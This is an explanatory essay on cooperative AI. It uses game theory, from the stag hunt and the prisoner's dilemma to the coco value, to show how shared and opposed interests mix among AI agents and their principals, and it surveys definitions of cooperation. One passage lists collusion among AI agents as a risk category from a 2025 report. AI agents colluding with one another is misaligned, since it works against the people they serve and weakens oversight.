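# Cooperation and conflict among AI agents and humans: where the boundary lies and why cooperative AI research treats them as one problem

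## Background: agents, games and the cooperative AI programme

Cooperative AI is a research programme that studies how people and AI systems, in any combination, can find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the field and set out its scope. The parties may be people, companies, states or machines. Their wishes may coincide or clash, and most often they do some of both. Much of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The subject involves two boundaries, one between cooperation and conflict, and the other between an AI system's relation to the person it serves and its relations to everybody else.

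In a full car park, a self-driving car stops to wait for a space that is about to come free, and it blocks the lane. The self-driving cars behind it, which belong to other people, need to get past and look elsewhere. Pulling aside would be little trouble for the first car, as long as none of the others then took the space. Dafoe and colleagues list this among the everyday cooperation problems of self-driving vehicles. If the other cars can make a promise that the first car can rely on, the lane clears and the first car still gets its space. Otherwise, it stays put and everyone waits, including passengers who never wanted that space. The cars and their owners' wishes are the same in both cases, and nobody intends any harm.

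### Four small games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number representing how much the player values the outcome. In a two-player payoff table, one player chooses the row and the other chooses the column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs. For two players with payoff functions u₁ and u₂, the pair (a, b) is an equilibrium when u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every other action a′ of the first player, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every other action b′ of the second. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it can still be bad for every player. To judge outcomes, economists use the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no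 change would make one player better off without making another worse off.

The simplest case is pure coordination. Two cars meet on an unmarked road and each must keep to one side.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both lie on the frontier. The players have a common interest, meaning that they rank the outcomes identically, but they can still crash. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that produced such a failure with language models. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which cars pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models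 without the special training. The researchers created the mismatch deliberately, so these results don't estimate how often it would happen on real roads. But each model had learned a workable rule, and testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together, or each can settle for a hare alone. Dafoe and colleagues give it these payoffs:

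| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| Hare | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

This game also has two equilibria, but here both hunters prefer the one in which they hunt stag together. Hunting stag is risky, because a lone stag hunter loses 1.2, while hunting hare yields 0 whatever the other hunter does. If p is the probability that the other hunts stag, joining in is worthwhile only when p − 1.2(1 − p) > 0, or p is above roughly 55 per cent. If each hunter thinks the other is less likely than that to hunt stag, both will hunt hare. Talking helps a good deal, because a hunter who says "stag" and expects to be believed does best by hunting stag.

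Talk does less in chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each would like the other to give way.

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight, and each driver prefers the one in which he goes straight. In a third, both choose at random, each going straight half the time. They then crash one time in four and average 1.5 each, less than the 2 each would get if both swerved. Announcing that he will go straight may not get a driver his preferred result, because the other can pretend not to have heard. If he could bind himself to going straight and the other believed it, the other's best reply would be to swerve. Of the four outcomes, only the crash lies off the frontier.

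The last game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two AI assistants book restaurant tables for different clients in a town with few good restaurants. Each can reserve the one table its client needs (cooperate) or reserve several and cancel the extras late (defect).

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other assistant cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is also the only outcome off the Pareto frontier. Taking turns exploiting each other would not help, because each assistant would average 2.5, less than the 3 it gets when both always cooperate. Game theorists call any situation of this kind, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if they all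 do, a social dilemma.

Repetition can change the answer even though the payoffs in each round and the players' goals stay the same. Suppose the assistants meet repeatedly, and each responds to a single defection by defecting in every later round. Restraint then earns 3 a round, while a grab earns 5 once and 1 in each round after that. If δ is the chance that another round follows, restraint is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

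### Principals, agents and who faces whom

In AI research, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, whether a person, an organisation or a machine. Economists and lawyers use the word in an older sense, for someone who acts on behalf of another person or body, called the principal. A booking assistant is an agent in both senses. Its principal is the client, and alignment is the match between the assistant's goals and the client's.

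Whether agents share a goal, and how easily their rules can be set in advance, depends on who the parties are. Kraus (1997), in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*, imagined companies that trade clothes and furniture online through automated buyers and sellers. Two agents of the same company work towards one goal, and the company can fix the rules of their dealings in advance. Agents of different companies each pursue their own company's benefit, though they may gain from a deal and their designers may agree on a protocol. Rules are hard to set in advance when a selling agent deals with a human customer, because people prefer looser conversation.

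AI can also serve as a tool in dealings between people, as when software translates for two negotiators. If two people each bring an AI assistant, the result depends on each assistant's alignment with its own principal as well as on how the two sides deal with each other. As machines improve, Dafoe and colleagues expect them to handle more of these interactions, and give the example of fully self-driving cars that coordinate directly. Skill with one kind of partner does not always carry over to another. Self-driving cars that coordinated well with other autonomous vehicles have struggled with human drivers who inch forward at junctions.

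### How the programme arose

Computer scientists had worked on cooperating machines for decades before cooperative AI had a name. Early distributed AI split a problem among several programs on a network. Durfee and Rosenschein's *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* recounts that the field generally assumed these programs would cooperate. In the well-known Contract Net scheme, a program announced a task, others replied with honest estimates of how well they could do it, and the best bidder took the job without having to be paid or persuaded. Even so, an important task could go unclaimed because the programs best suited to it were busy with work that others could have done.

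Other researchers dropped the assumption of goodwill. They borrowed the self-interested agent from economics and asked when such agents would still reach agreement. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) found that a deal-making procedure let agents with different goals coordinate for mutual benefit in some cases where they could not have done so without communication.

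Kraus extended this to a data storage problem in which several information servers, each with its own costs and revenues, must agree on which of them will hold each new batch of data. They take turns proposing an allocation, which the others can accept, reject or respond to by leaving the negotiation, and delay leaves them all worse off. Kraus reports simple, stable strategies that lead to efficient agreement without delay, with better results than the fixed allocation rule then in use. The servers have mixed motives, because some deals are better than no deal for all of them but their interests also partly conflict. Dafoe and colleagues credit Kraus with arguing that AI research should study such cases alongside those of pure common interest. That is a fair reading, though the main thesis of Kraus's paper is the broader one that designers of agents should borrow methods from game theory,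 operations research, physics and philosophy according to the task.

By 2020 the most famous results in multi-agent AI had come from chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. Dafoe and colleagues tried to measure this focus on pure conflict by sorting papers with keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma". About 10 to 15 per cent of the citations from machine learning and reinforcement learning papers to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. They acknowledge that keyword sorting is a rough method, but the gap is wide. They wrote their agenda for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in December 2020.

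*Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground* followed as a commentary in *Nature* in May 2021. It argued that the skills of cooperation are unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's summary, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The commentary also announced a charity, the Cooperative AI Foundation, with $15 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that has since become Macroscopic Ventures, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. The foundation lists four of the commentary's six authors as trustees, along with a grantmaking officer of Macroscopic Ventures. A fairly small group therefore wrote the founding texts and oversees the money, so agreement between the texts and the foundation is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

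The foundation's 2025 risk report, by Hammond and colleagues, turned from opportunities to dangers and sorted failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The emphasis has continued to change. In spring 2026 the foundation advertised for its first chief executive. The advertisement, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Chief Executive Officer*, describes the mission as understanding and controlling how far AI systems cooperate, which is a different aim from making them cooperate more. It adds that the foundation's basic understanding of what cooperative AI means "may need to evolve". *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced the appointment of Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategist at the UK AI Security Institute, with a start date in October.

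### Why the new money is for agents with different principals

On 11 June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a research fund of up to $10 million with three partners: Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British public research agency ARIA. Google's charitable arm also supports the fund. Projects can receive up to $300,000, or up to $1 million in a higher tier, for one to two years of work, according to the foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The partners planned to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

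The fund is for research on large populations of agents deployed by many different actors, although the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* acknowledges that most multi-agent systems in use are teams under a single principal. The restaurant assistants show why the fund has this focus. Suppose one company runs both assistants and cares only about their total payoff. The totals in the four cells of the table are 6, 5, 5 and 2, so the company tells both assistants to cooperate and there is no dilemma. Now suppose each assistant has its own client again and is perfectly aligned with that client. Each defects, because defecting serves its client best whatever the other does, and both clients end up with 1. Better alignment would not help, because each assistant defects in order to serve its client faithfully. Hammond and colleagues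 make the general point that aligning AI agents with different actors is not enough to prevent conflict if the interests of those actors diverge.

Teams of agents under one principal also fail, as the clash of driving rules shows, but that principal bears the loss and has the authority to fix the fault. When agents serve different principals, the incentive to fix faults is weaker. A developer can test its own model, and according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), most safety evaluations examine models in isolation. But no developer controls the agents its model will meet, and other people bear part of the harm from a bad encounter. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects markets to solve some of these problems, and the fund is for the rest. No one yet knows how many will remain. The proposed work includes simulated marketplaces for observing many agents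 at once, stress tests of the protocols agents use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments, and methods for monitoring whole populations of agents after release.

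## Shared and opposed interests within the same game

The four games in the previous section differ in how far the players' wishes agree. The economist Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, arranged such games along a range with a pure case at each end. Plotting each outcome as a point, with the first player's payoff on the horizontal axis and the second player's on the vertical axis, shows where a game falls. In a game of pure common interest, the points lie on an upward-sloping line, so whatever is better for one player is better for the other. In pure conflict, the line slopes downwards, so whatever is better for one is worse for the other. A game has mixed motives when the players rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way and at least one pair in opposite ways.

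Schelling illustrated pure conflict, pure common interest and mixed motives with the same example. Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty are on separate trains, cannot communicate, and must each decide whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both win whenever they get off at the same station, it is pure common interest. If both win by meeting, but Holmes wins more at one station and Moriarty more at the other, they have mixed motives. Only the rewards differ among the three versions.

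Opposite rankings don't guarantee pure conflict if the players can agree to toss a coin. Suppose three outcomes pay the two players 10 and 0, 8 and 8, and 0 and 10. The players rank these outcomes in opposite orders, but both prefer a certain 8 to a coin toss between the other two outcomes, which is worth 5 to each on average. For such cases Schelling added a stricter test, that the payoff pairs must lie on a straight line when plotted on a graph. Zero-sum games, in which the two payoffs always add up to zero, pass this test.

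Schelling thought pure conflict was so unusual that no war would qualify except one of complete extermination. Opposing armies normally both want to avoid some of the possible destruction, and a union gains nothing from a strike that ruins the employer.

### Counting the possible games

Pure cases are also rare among mathematically possible games. If two players have two actions each, there are four outcomes, which each player can rank without ties in 4! = 24 ways, giving 24 × 24 = 576 games. Many of these differ only in how the actions are labelled. Counting those as the same game leaves 144 distinct games, or 78 if the players are interchangeable too, according to *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024). Dafoe and colleagues use the 144 games, from a taxonomy that Robinson and Goforth popularised, to argue that the overwhelming majority of situations involve some common interest.

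Whatever the first player's ranking, exactly one of the second player's 24 possible rankings is its reverse, and exactly one is identical to it. Pure conflict therefore makes up one game in 24, or 6 of the 144, and pure common interest makes up another 6. The remaining 132 games are mixed. Dafoe and colleagues are right that 138 of the 144 games contain some common interest, but 138 also contain some conflict of interest.

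The numbers also depend on the definition of conflict. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) applies a looser test to the list of 78 games, counting a game as free of conflict if the players share a favourite outcome. They do in 21 of the games. The stag hunt has no conflict on this test, because both hunters most prefer hunting stag together. On Schelling's test it has mixed motives, because if only one of them is going to hunt stag, each would rather it were the other.

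The share of possible games that are of a given kind also doesn't show how often that kind occurs in life. With n outcomes, two rankings chosen at random are exact opposites with probability 1/n!. That is 1 in 24 for four outcomes, but 1 in 362,880 for the nine outcomes of a game with three actions each. Exact opposition and exact agreement both become less likely as the number of outcomes grows, so the drop doesn't mean that a third action makes players friendlier. Real encounters are also far from random draws. People look for trades that suit both sides, and they deliberately set up contests, such as chess matches, that only one side can win.

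Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare in the real world, but they don't measure how rare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's teaching page *Mixed Motive Settings* goes further and describes virtually all dealings between people as mixed. This is a plausible judgement about life, since the members of a family or a workplace rarely want exactly the same things or exactly opposite things, but the 144 games add little support to it.

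The argument is stronger for larger groups. Given any two outcomes, if three players each prefer one to the other, at least two of them must prefer the same one. Those two share an interest, even if only against the third. Pure conflict among all players is therefore impossible in a game with three or more players, unless many of them are indifferent between outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues note that a larger game could consist of separate two-player contests, but only if no player can intervene in another pair's contest.

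Both extremes can also occur in the same game. Schelling describes an experiment by Moore and Berkowitz in which two teams of three competed. Team-mates had identical interests, and the two teams had opposed ones. All six players shared one telephone line and had not agreed on any codes beforehand, so the other team heard whatever a player told a team-mate.

### Splitting one game into two

Rankings show whether the players disagree, but they hide how much is at stake. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the payoffs themselves to separate the shared interests from the opposed ones. Let A stand for the first player's payoffs and B for the second player's. Then

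(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

Every two-player game is the sum of a team game and a zero-sum game, and there is only one way to split it like this. In the team game, both players receive the average of their two original payoffs. In the zero-sum game, the player with the higher original payoff gains half the difference between the two payoffs, and the other loses the same amount.

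In one example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers a day and a beach with 200. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1. If they choose the same place, they split the customers there equally.

| First vendor, second vendor | Payoffs | Team part | Zero-sum part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, airport | 120, 40 | 80, 80 | 40, −40 |
| Airport, beach | 240, 200 | 220, 220 | 20, −20 |
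| Beach, airport | 600, 80 | 340, 340 | 260, −260 |
| Beach, beach | 300, 100 | 200, 200 | 100, −100 |

Each vendor does better at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and earn a total of $400. Their total would rise to $680 if the second vendor went to the airport, but that vendor would then make $80 instead of $100.

Kalai and Kalai calculate a settlement from the two parts. In the team part, the best outcome gives each vendor $340. In the zero-sum part, the first vendor can guarantee itself $100 by going to the beach, and the second can prevent it from getting more by going there too. The settlement therefore gives the first vendor $340 + $100 = $440 and the second $340 − $100 = $240. Kalai and Kalai call this pair the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. To reach it, the first vendor goes to the beach, the second goes to the airport, and the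 first pays the second $160. Each is then $140 better off than if both had gone to the beach.

The vendors choose their locations to make the team part as large as possible, and the zero-sum part affects only how they divide the money. Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only settlement that meets five conditions, including that the total must be as large as possible and that a player must never lose by gaining an extra option. They propose it as a recommendation for an arbitrator and don't claim that it predicts what people will do.

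The restaurant assistants' prisoner's dilemma from the previous section shows how the two parts can conflict. In the team part, each assistant gets 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. In the zero-sum part, each gets 0 if they act alike, but if they differ, the defector gains 2.5 and the cooperator loses 2.5. Defecting instead of cooperating therefore always raises an assistant's zero-sum payoff by 2.5. It lowers the team payoff by 0.5 if the other assistant cooperates and by 1.5 if the other defects. Because the gain is larger in both cases, each assistant defects, even though the team part favours cooperation.

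The same calculation for all four games shows how the balance varies.

| Change of action | Other player's action | Team part | Zero-sum part | Net effect on own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination: left to right | Left | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Coordination: left to right | Right | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Stag hunt: stag to hare | Stag | −1.6 | +0.6 | −1 |
| Stag hunt: stag to hare | Hare | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
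| Chicken: swerve to straight | Swerve | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Chicken: swerve to straight | Straight | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate to defect | Cooperate | −0.5 | +2.5 | +2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate to defect | Defect | −1.5 | +2.5 | +1 |

Of the four games, only the coordination game has no zero-sum part. In chicken, the common interest in avoiding a crash outweighs the zero-sum part when the other driver goes straight, but nothing restrains a driver from going straight when the other swerves. The prisoner's dilemma is the only game of the four in which the zero-sum part outweighs the common interest whatever the other player does.

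A small conflict of interest can keep players from a large shared gain. In the traveller's dilemma, two travellers each claim between $2 and $100 from an airline for identical damaged luggage. The airline pays each of them the lower claim. If the claims differ, it adds $2 for the traveller who claimed less and deducts $2 from the other. The payoffs split into a team part, which is the lower claim, and a zero-sum part, which is never more than $2. But undercutting an equal claim by $1 loses $1 in the team part and gains $2 in the zero-sum part, so each traveller has a reason to go just below the other. The only equilibrium is for both to claim $2. People often claim much more. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (Rong and Halpern, 2018) reports that when Becker, Carter and Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies, 37 of 51 chose $90 or more and only three chose $2.

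The boundary between shared and opposed interests lies within these games, because a single choice affects both. An assistant can't cooperate in the team part while defecting in the zero-sum part, and sorting games into cooperative and competitive ones would miss this. In the preface to the 1980 edition of his book, Schelling recalled that the idea had been new to John Strachey, a Marxist economist who became Britain's defence minister. Strachey had known that conflict and common interest could coexist, but had assumed they were essentially separable.

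### What the split requires

The coco value assumes that the players can make binding agreements and pay each other. Without payments, the vendors could still toss a coin each day to decide who gets the beach. They would then earn $420 and $140 on average, a total of $560 instead of $680.

The split also requires payoffs in a common unit, such as dollars. Suppose the second restaurant assistant's payoffs are doubled, as if they were written in a currency worth half as much. Its preferences haven't changed, and the assistants still face a prisoner's dilemma. But the totals in the four cells change from 6, 5, 5 and 2 to 9, 10, 5 and 3, so the team now does best when the first assistant cooperates and the second exploits it. If the payoffs are money, they can be converted to one currency, but there may be no correct way to put how much two clients value a dinner on the same scale.

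Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, note that the split works for any number of players. The second step works only for two, because it relies on the amount each player can guarantee in a zero-sum contest, and the theory they use defines that value only for two players. With three players, two of them may gain by joining forces.

### Measuring the conflict of interest

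Two games can have the same coco value but very different amounts of conflict. In *An Index of Competitiveness and Cooperativeness for Normal-Form Games*, Demuynck, Seel and Tran (2022) built a measure from the same split, based on how far a game is from its zero-sum part and from its team part. They compare it with the coco value in an online appendix. In one of their games, the second player always gets exactly 50 more than the first, so their interests don't conflict and they need only find the outcome that is best for both. In another, the first player's result in the zero-sum part ranges from −300 to 250, while the team part varies only between 80 and 120. Both games have a coco value of 95 for the first player and 145 for the second.

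The political scientist Robert Axelrod had proposed another measure of conflict of interest in 1967, and it doesn't need a common unit. Imagine two firms that must agree on a technical standard. The first firm's favourite would pay them 4 and 3, the second firm's favourite would pay them 3 and 4, and failure to agree would pay them 1 and 2. Now draw a rectangle from the no-agreement point (1, 2) to the point (4, 4), where each firm would get its own best result. The firms can't both have everything they want, so part of the rectangle is out of reach. Axelrod's measure is the share of the rectangle that is out of reach. For these payoffs, Hausken (2007), in *Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria*, calculates it as

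(4 − 3)(4 − 3) / ((4 − 1)(4 − 2)) = 1/6.

Doubling one firm's payoffs would double both areas and leave the answer unchanged.

Hausken objects that Axelrod's measure captures how much the players' wishes clash, not what they do about it. If both firms got 0 when they failed to agree, the measure would fall from 1/6 to 1/16, because the two standards would look more alike compared with failure. Hausken expects more conflict in that case, because a firm that knows failure would hurt its rival badly will expect the rival to give in, and will insist more fiercely on its own standard. If failure wouldn't hurt the rival, the rival will certainly hold out, and the sensible reply is to give way without a fight. The disagreement is partly about the word "conflict". Axelrod measured a conflict of interest, while Hausken wanted to know how often the players would carry out their threats.

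### Rewards can move the boundary

The split depends on the payoffs, so changing them can turn one kind of game into another. In the previous section, the zero-sum part disappeared when one company owned both restaurant assistants and cared only about their total. New options can have a similar effect. Schelling pointed out that two partners' interests are no longer identical if one can threaten to spoil the result unless the other pays. Conversely, if one player in a pure conflict can offer the other compensation for giving way, they have something to bargain about.

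Tournaments can remove the common interest by accident. Researchers often look for good cooperative strategies by asking people to submit programs that play against each other, and prizes and attention usually go to the highest-ranked programs. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explains why this gives entrants a reason to harm each other, even if they wish no one ill. Suppose a program occasionally gets the chance to secretly take away 100 of its opponent's points without losing any of its own. If its author earned money in proportion to the program's own points, the author would have no reason to use that chance. If the reward depends on rank, the author always has a reason, because the opponent may fall below the program in the table. It would even be worth giving up a few points to do the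 damage.

With only two entrants, such a tournament is pure conflict. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) makes the related point that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if the players care only about the difference between their payoffs. That difference is exactly twice the zero-sum part of the split, and the team part cancels out. In the restaurant game, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both give a difference of 0, so a player who cares only about being ahead has no reason to prefer 3 each to 1 each.

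More entrants weaken the incentive, since a random opponent is unlikely to be a close rival, but it can return in full if only two programs have a real chance of winning and can recognise each other. Oesterheld guesses that the incentive mattered little in most past prisoner's dilemma tournaments, because that game offers few ways to hurt an opponent without giving up many points. More complex games may offer many such ways.

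His remedy is to divide the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against programs from the other group, and the organisers rank it only against programs from its own, so harming an opponent doesn't improve its rank. But each program then meets only about half as many opponents, which makes its score a less reliable guide to its quality. The remedy could also fail if outsiders merged the two rankings and treated the highest scorer as the real winner, because entrants who cared about that title would again have a reason to harm their opponents.

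People may also treat a mixed game as a contest even when the rewards don't justify it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven studied players who always use the maximin rule, which means choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The rule is rational in a two-player zero-sum game, but it can lead to poor results in other games. In the stag hunt, two maximin hunters settle for hare, because the worst result is to hunt stag alone. But in chicken, the rule makes both drivers swerve, which leaves them better off than the equilibrium where both choose at random. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when one player has at least two actions and the other at least three, there is a range of games in which two maximin players both do better than in any Nash equilibrium. They conclude that there is no general reason to expect poor results to make zero-sum thinking die out.

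## What cooperation, coordination and conflict mean

Two drivers who play chicken by the maximin rule both swerve, and each gets a payoff of 2. Whether this counts as cooperation depends on whether the word describes interests, conduct or outcomes. The drivers' interests are mixed, and their conduct is purely defensive because neither considers the other's result. The outcome is as good for the pair as if they had agreed to swerve. Everyday words often don't distinguish these three senses. For example, "conflict" can mean that a union and an employer want different wages, that the union has gone on strike, or that the strike has left both sides poorer.

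*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) quantifies the difference with a road example. Two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each, and a seafront road, worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or 2 by the sea. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If each could have its favourite result, they would average 6. But only one car can have the motorway to itself, so the best average they can reach is 4, with one car on each road. The drop from 6 to 4 comes from the clash of interests, and no amount of skill would remove it. The further drop from 4 to 3 comes from both cars choosing the motorway.

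### Definitions of cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues say that agents cooperate when they look for ways to improve their joint welfare. They consider this problem fairly well defined for any given situation and set of agents, but their definition does not specify whether everyone must gain or only the total must rise. If both restaurant assistants are defecting and one switches to cooperating, the total rises from 2 to 5, but the payoff of the assistant that switched falls from 1 to 0. Dafoe and colleagues probably mean that everyone must gain, because they hold that cooperation is impossible only when interests are purely opposed. If raising the total were enough, cooperation could be possible even then. In the previous section's example of opposite rankings, moving from 10 and 0 to 8 and 8 raises the total from 10 to 16.

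An agent can look for joint gains without being kind, as a selfish bargainer does when it wants a deal for its own benefit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that cooperation in this field can describe patterns that incentives, permissions and rules produce, even when the agents have no goodwill or conscious intention.

Some researchers who study people working with language models define cooperation more narrowly. *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (2025) formalises it as a person and a model maximising a shared utility function. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, describes it as voluntary joint effort towards agreed goals. Both definitions fit a writer and an assistant working to finish the same essay. The formal definition excludes the restaurant assistants, whose clients have different interests,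 and the survey's definition covers them only once they have agreed on a goal. It is also unclear what "voluntary" means for a machine that can't refuse.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest 2024* (2024), which announced a competition for language-model agents, defines "cooperative intelligence" as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across diverse settings and partners. This is a trait of agents instead of a kind of act, so a single deal that benefits both sides is weak evidence of it, and an agent could have the ability without using it. The agent's reasons don't matter, so it still qualifies if it treats others well only because that is the surest way to its own goals.

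Measuring the trait again raised the question of whether to count conduct or results. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest whose organisers placed each entrant's agent in unfamiliar simulated situations, such as haggling or a labour dispute. In some runs, copies of the agent made up the majority, which tested whether they would keep cooperating when they met a different strategy. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with a population that had its own habits. The organisers designed the situations so that an agent could do well only by finding mutual gains. But they avoided adding up welfare, because comparing one party's gain with another's raises old and unsolved problems. They instead classified strategies as cooperative or non-cooperative beforehand,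 and scored an agent by the share of the population that played jointly cooperative strategies.

The definition refers to welfare, while the score measures conduct. The two agree as long as the organisers have labelled the strategies correctly, which is easier in a scenario they designed than in an open market. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) uses payoffs instead. If two competent agents are willing to cooperate, their joint payoffs should come close to those of an efficient equilibrium. This approach doesn't require labelling strategies, but it is little help with a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which has no efficient equilibrium.

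Biologists need a definition of cooperation that works for bacteria, so it can't depend on intentions. West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, count a behaviour as cooperation if it benefits another individual and natural selection favours it at least partly for that reason. The second condition excludes cases like elephant dung, which benefits dung beetles but which elephants would produce anyway. Similarly, two species of bacteria that feed on each other's waste are not cooperating if each is just getting rid of what it doesn't need. They would be cooperating if one species evolved to produce more waste because this made the other thrive and produce more in return. The definition covers help that leaves the helper worse off as well as help that benefits both sides.

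West and colleagues write about organisms, but their definition extends fairly naturally to machines, with training or a designer's choices replacing natural selection. A behaviour would then count as cooperation if it survived training because it helped somebody else. Someone who sees only the finished system may be unable to tell whether it did.

Philosophers who study joint action usually require much more. The best-known account is Michael Bratman's from 1992, which *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) summarises. In his account, the participants each intend the joint activity, and their individual plans for it mesh. They respond to each other, and they are committed to the activity and to supporting one another in it. Two people who paint the same house satisfy these conditions if they divide up the walls and one would fetch the other a ladder.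 If neither knows or cares that the other is painting, they share a purpose but aren't cooperating.

*On cooperation in multi-agent systems* (Doran, Franklin and colleagues, 1997) reports a panel discussion in which computer scientists disagreed about whether cooperation requires an intention to cooperate. Doran and Franklin did not require one, but Norman did, and he concluded that machines with only fixed behaviours and no explicit goals could not cooperate, however well their designers had coordinated them. His definition also excludes much ordinary business. In one example, an agent that has agreed to design a computer network pays another agent to survey the site. Both benefit, but Norman denies that they are cooperating, because the surveyor wants the fee and not the network. The same transaction would count as cooperation if both agents belonged to one organisation and shared its goal.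 This use of the word is defensible, but it would put most trade outside cooperative AI, which is largely about deals between parties who want different things.

Engineers who design cockpits and vehicle controls use a definition of cooperation, from the psychologist Jean-Michel Hoc, that lies between these positions. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2022) restates its two minimum conditions: each agent pursues goals and can interfere with the other's activity, and each tries to manage that interference to make the other's activity, or any common task, easier. Agents can therefore cooperate without a common task. Hoc distinguished between dealing with interference as it happens, agreeing in advance who does what, and developing a shared code and a picture of how the partner works.

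*Cooperation between drivers and automation* applies this definition to cars. It treats the driver and the car's automation as separate agents whose interference can be helpful, as when each checks the other, or harmful, as when they work against each other. The definition is useful for situations with mixed motives because it assumes the parties will get in each other's way. It also requires effort from both sides, so an assistant and its partner don't meet it if only the assistant makes room for the other.

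| Definition | What a machine would need | Does it need intentions? |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking joint welfare (Dafoe and colleagues) | Interests, its own or its principal's, and some way of searching for joint gains | Only the aim of finding such gains, for whatever reason |
| Cooperative intelligence (Cooperative AI Foundation) | Goals, and the skill to reach them in ways that also help others, with many partners | No intention to help |
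| Selected benefit (West and colleagues) | A history in which the behaviour persisted because it helped others | No |
| Shared cooperative activity (Bratman) | A representation of the joint activity, plans that mesh and readiness to help | Yes, and the partner needs them too |
| Managing interference (Hoc) | Goals, the ability to notice clashes and an effort to ease the other's work | An aim of easing the other's work, but no shared goal |

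Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, doubt that a precise definition is the right goal. They treat human–machine cooperation as a cluster of typical features, much as Wittgenstein treated the word "game". These features include compatible goals, a way to settle disagreements, and abilities and intentions that each side can predict. This approach suits an engineer who wants to improve a cockpit, since more of each feature is generally better. It is less helpful for deciding whether two pricing programs are cooperating, because it provides no way to classify a case with only half of the features.

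### Coordination

Coordination means choosing actions that fit together, and it doesn't require aligned interests. Duellists coordinate when they meet at the same field at dawn. In the game of chicken, the drivers' actions fit together when one swerves and the other goes straight, even though the driver who swerves would have preferred the other to do it.

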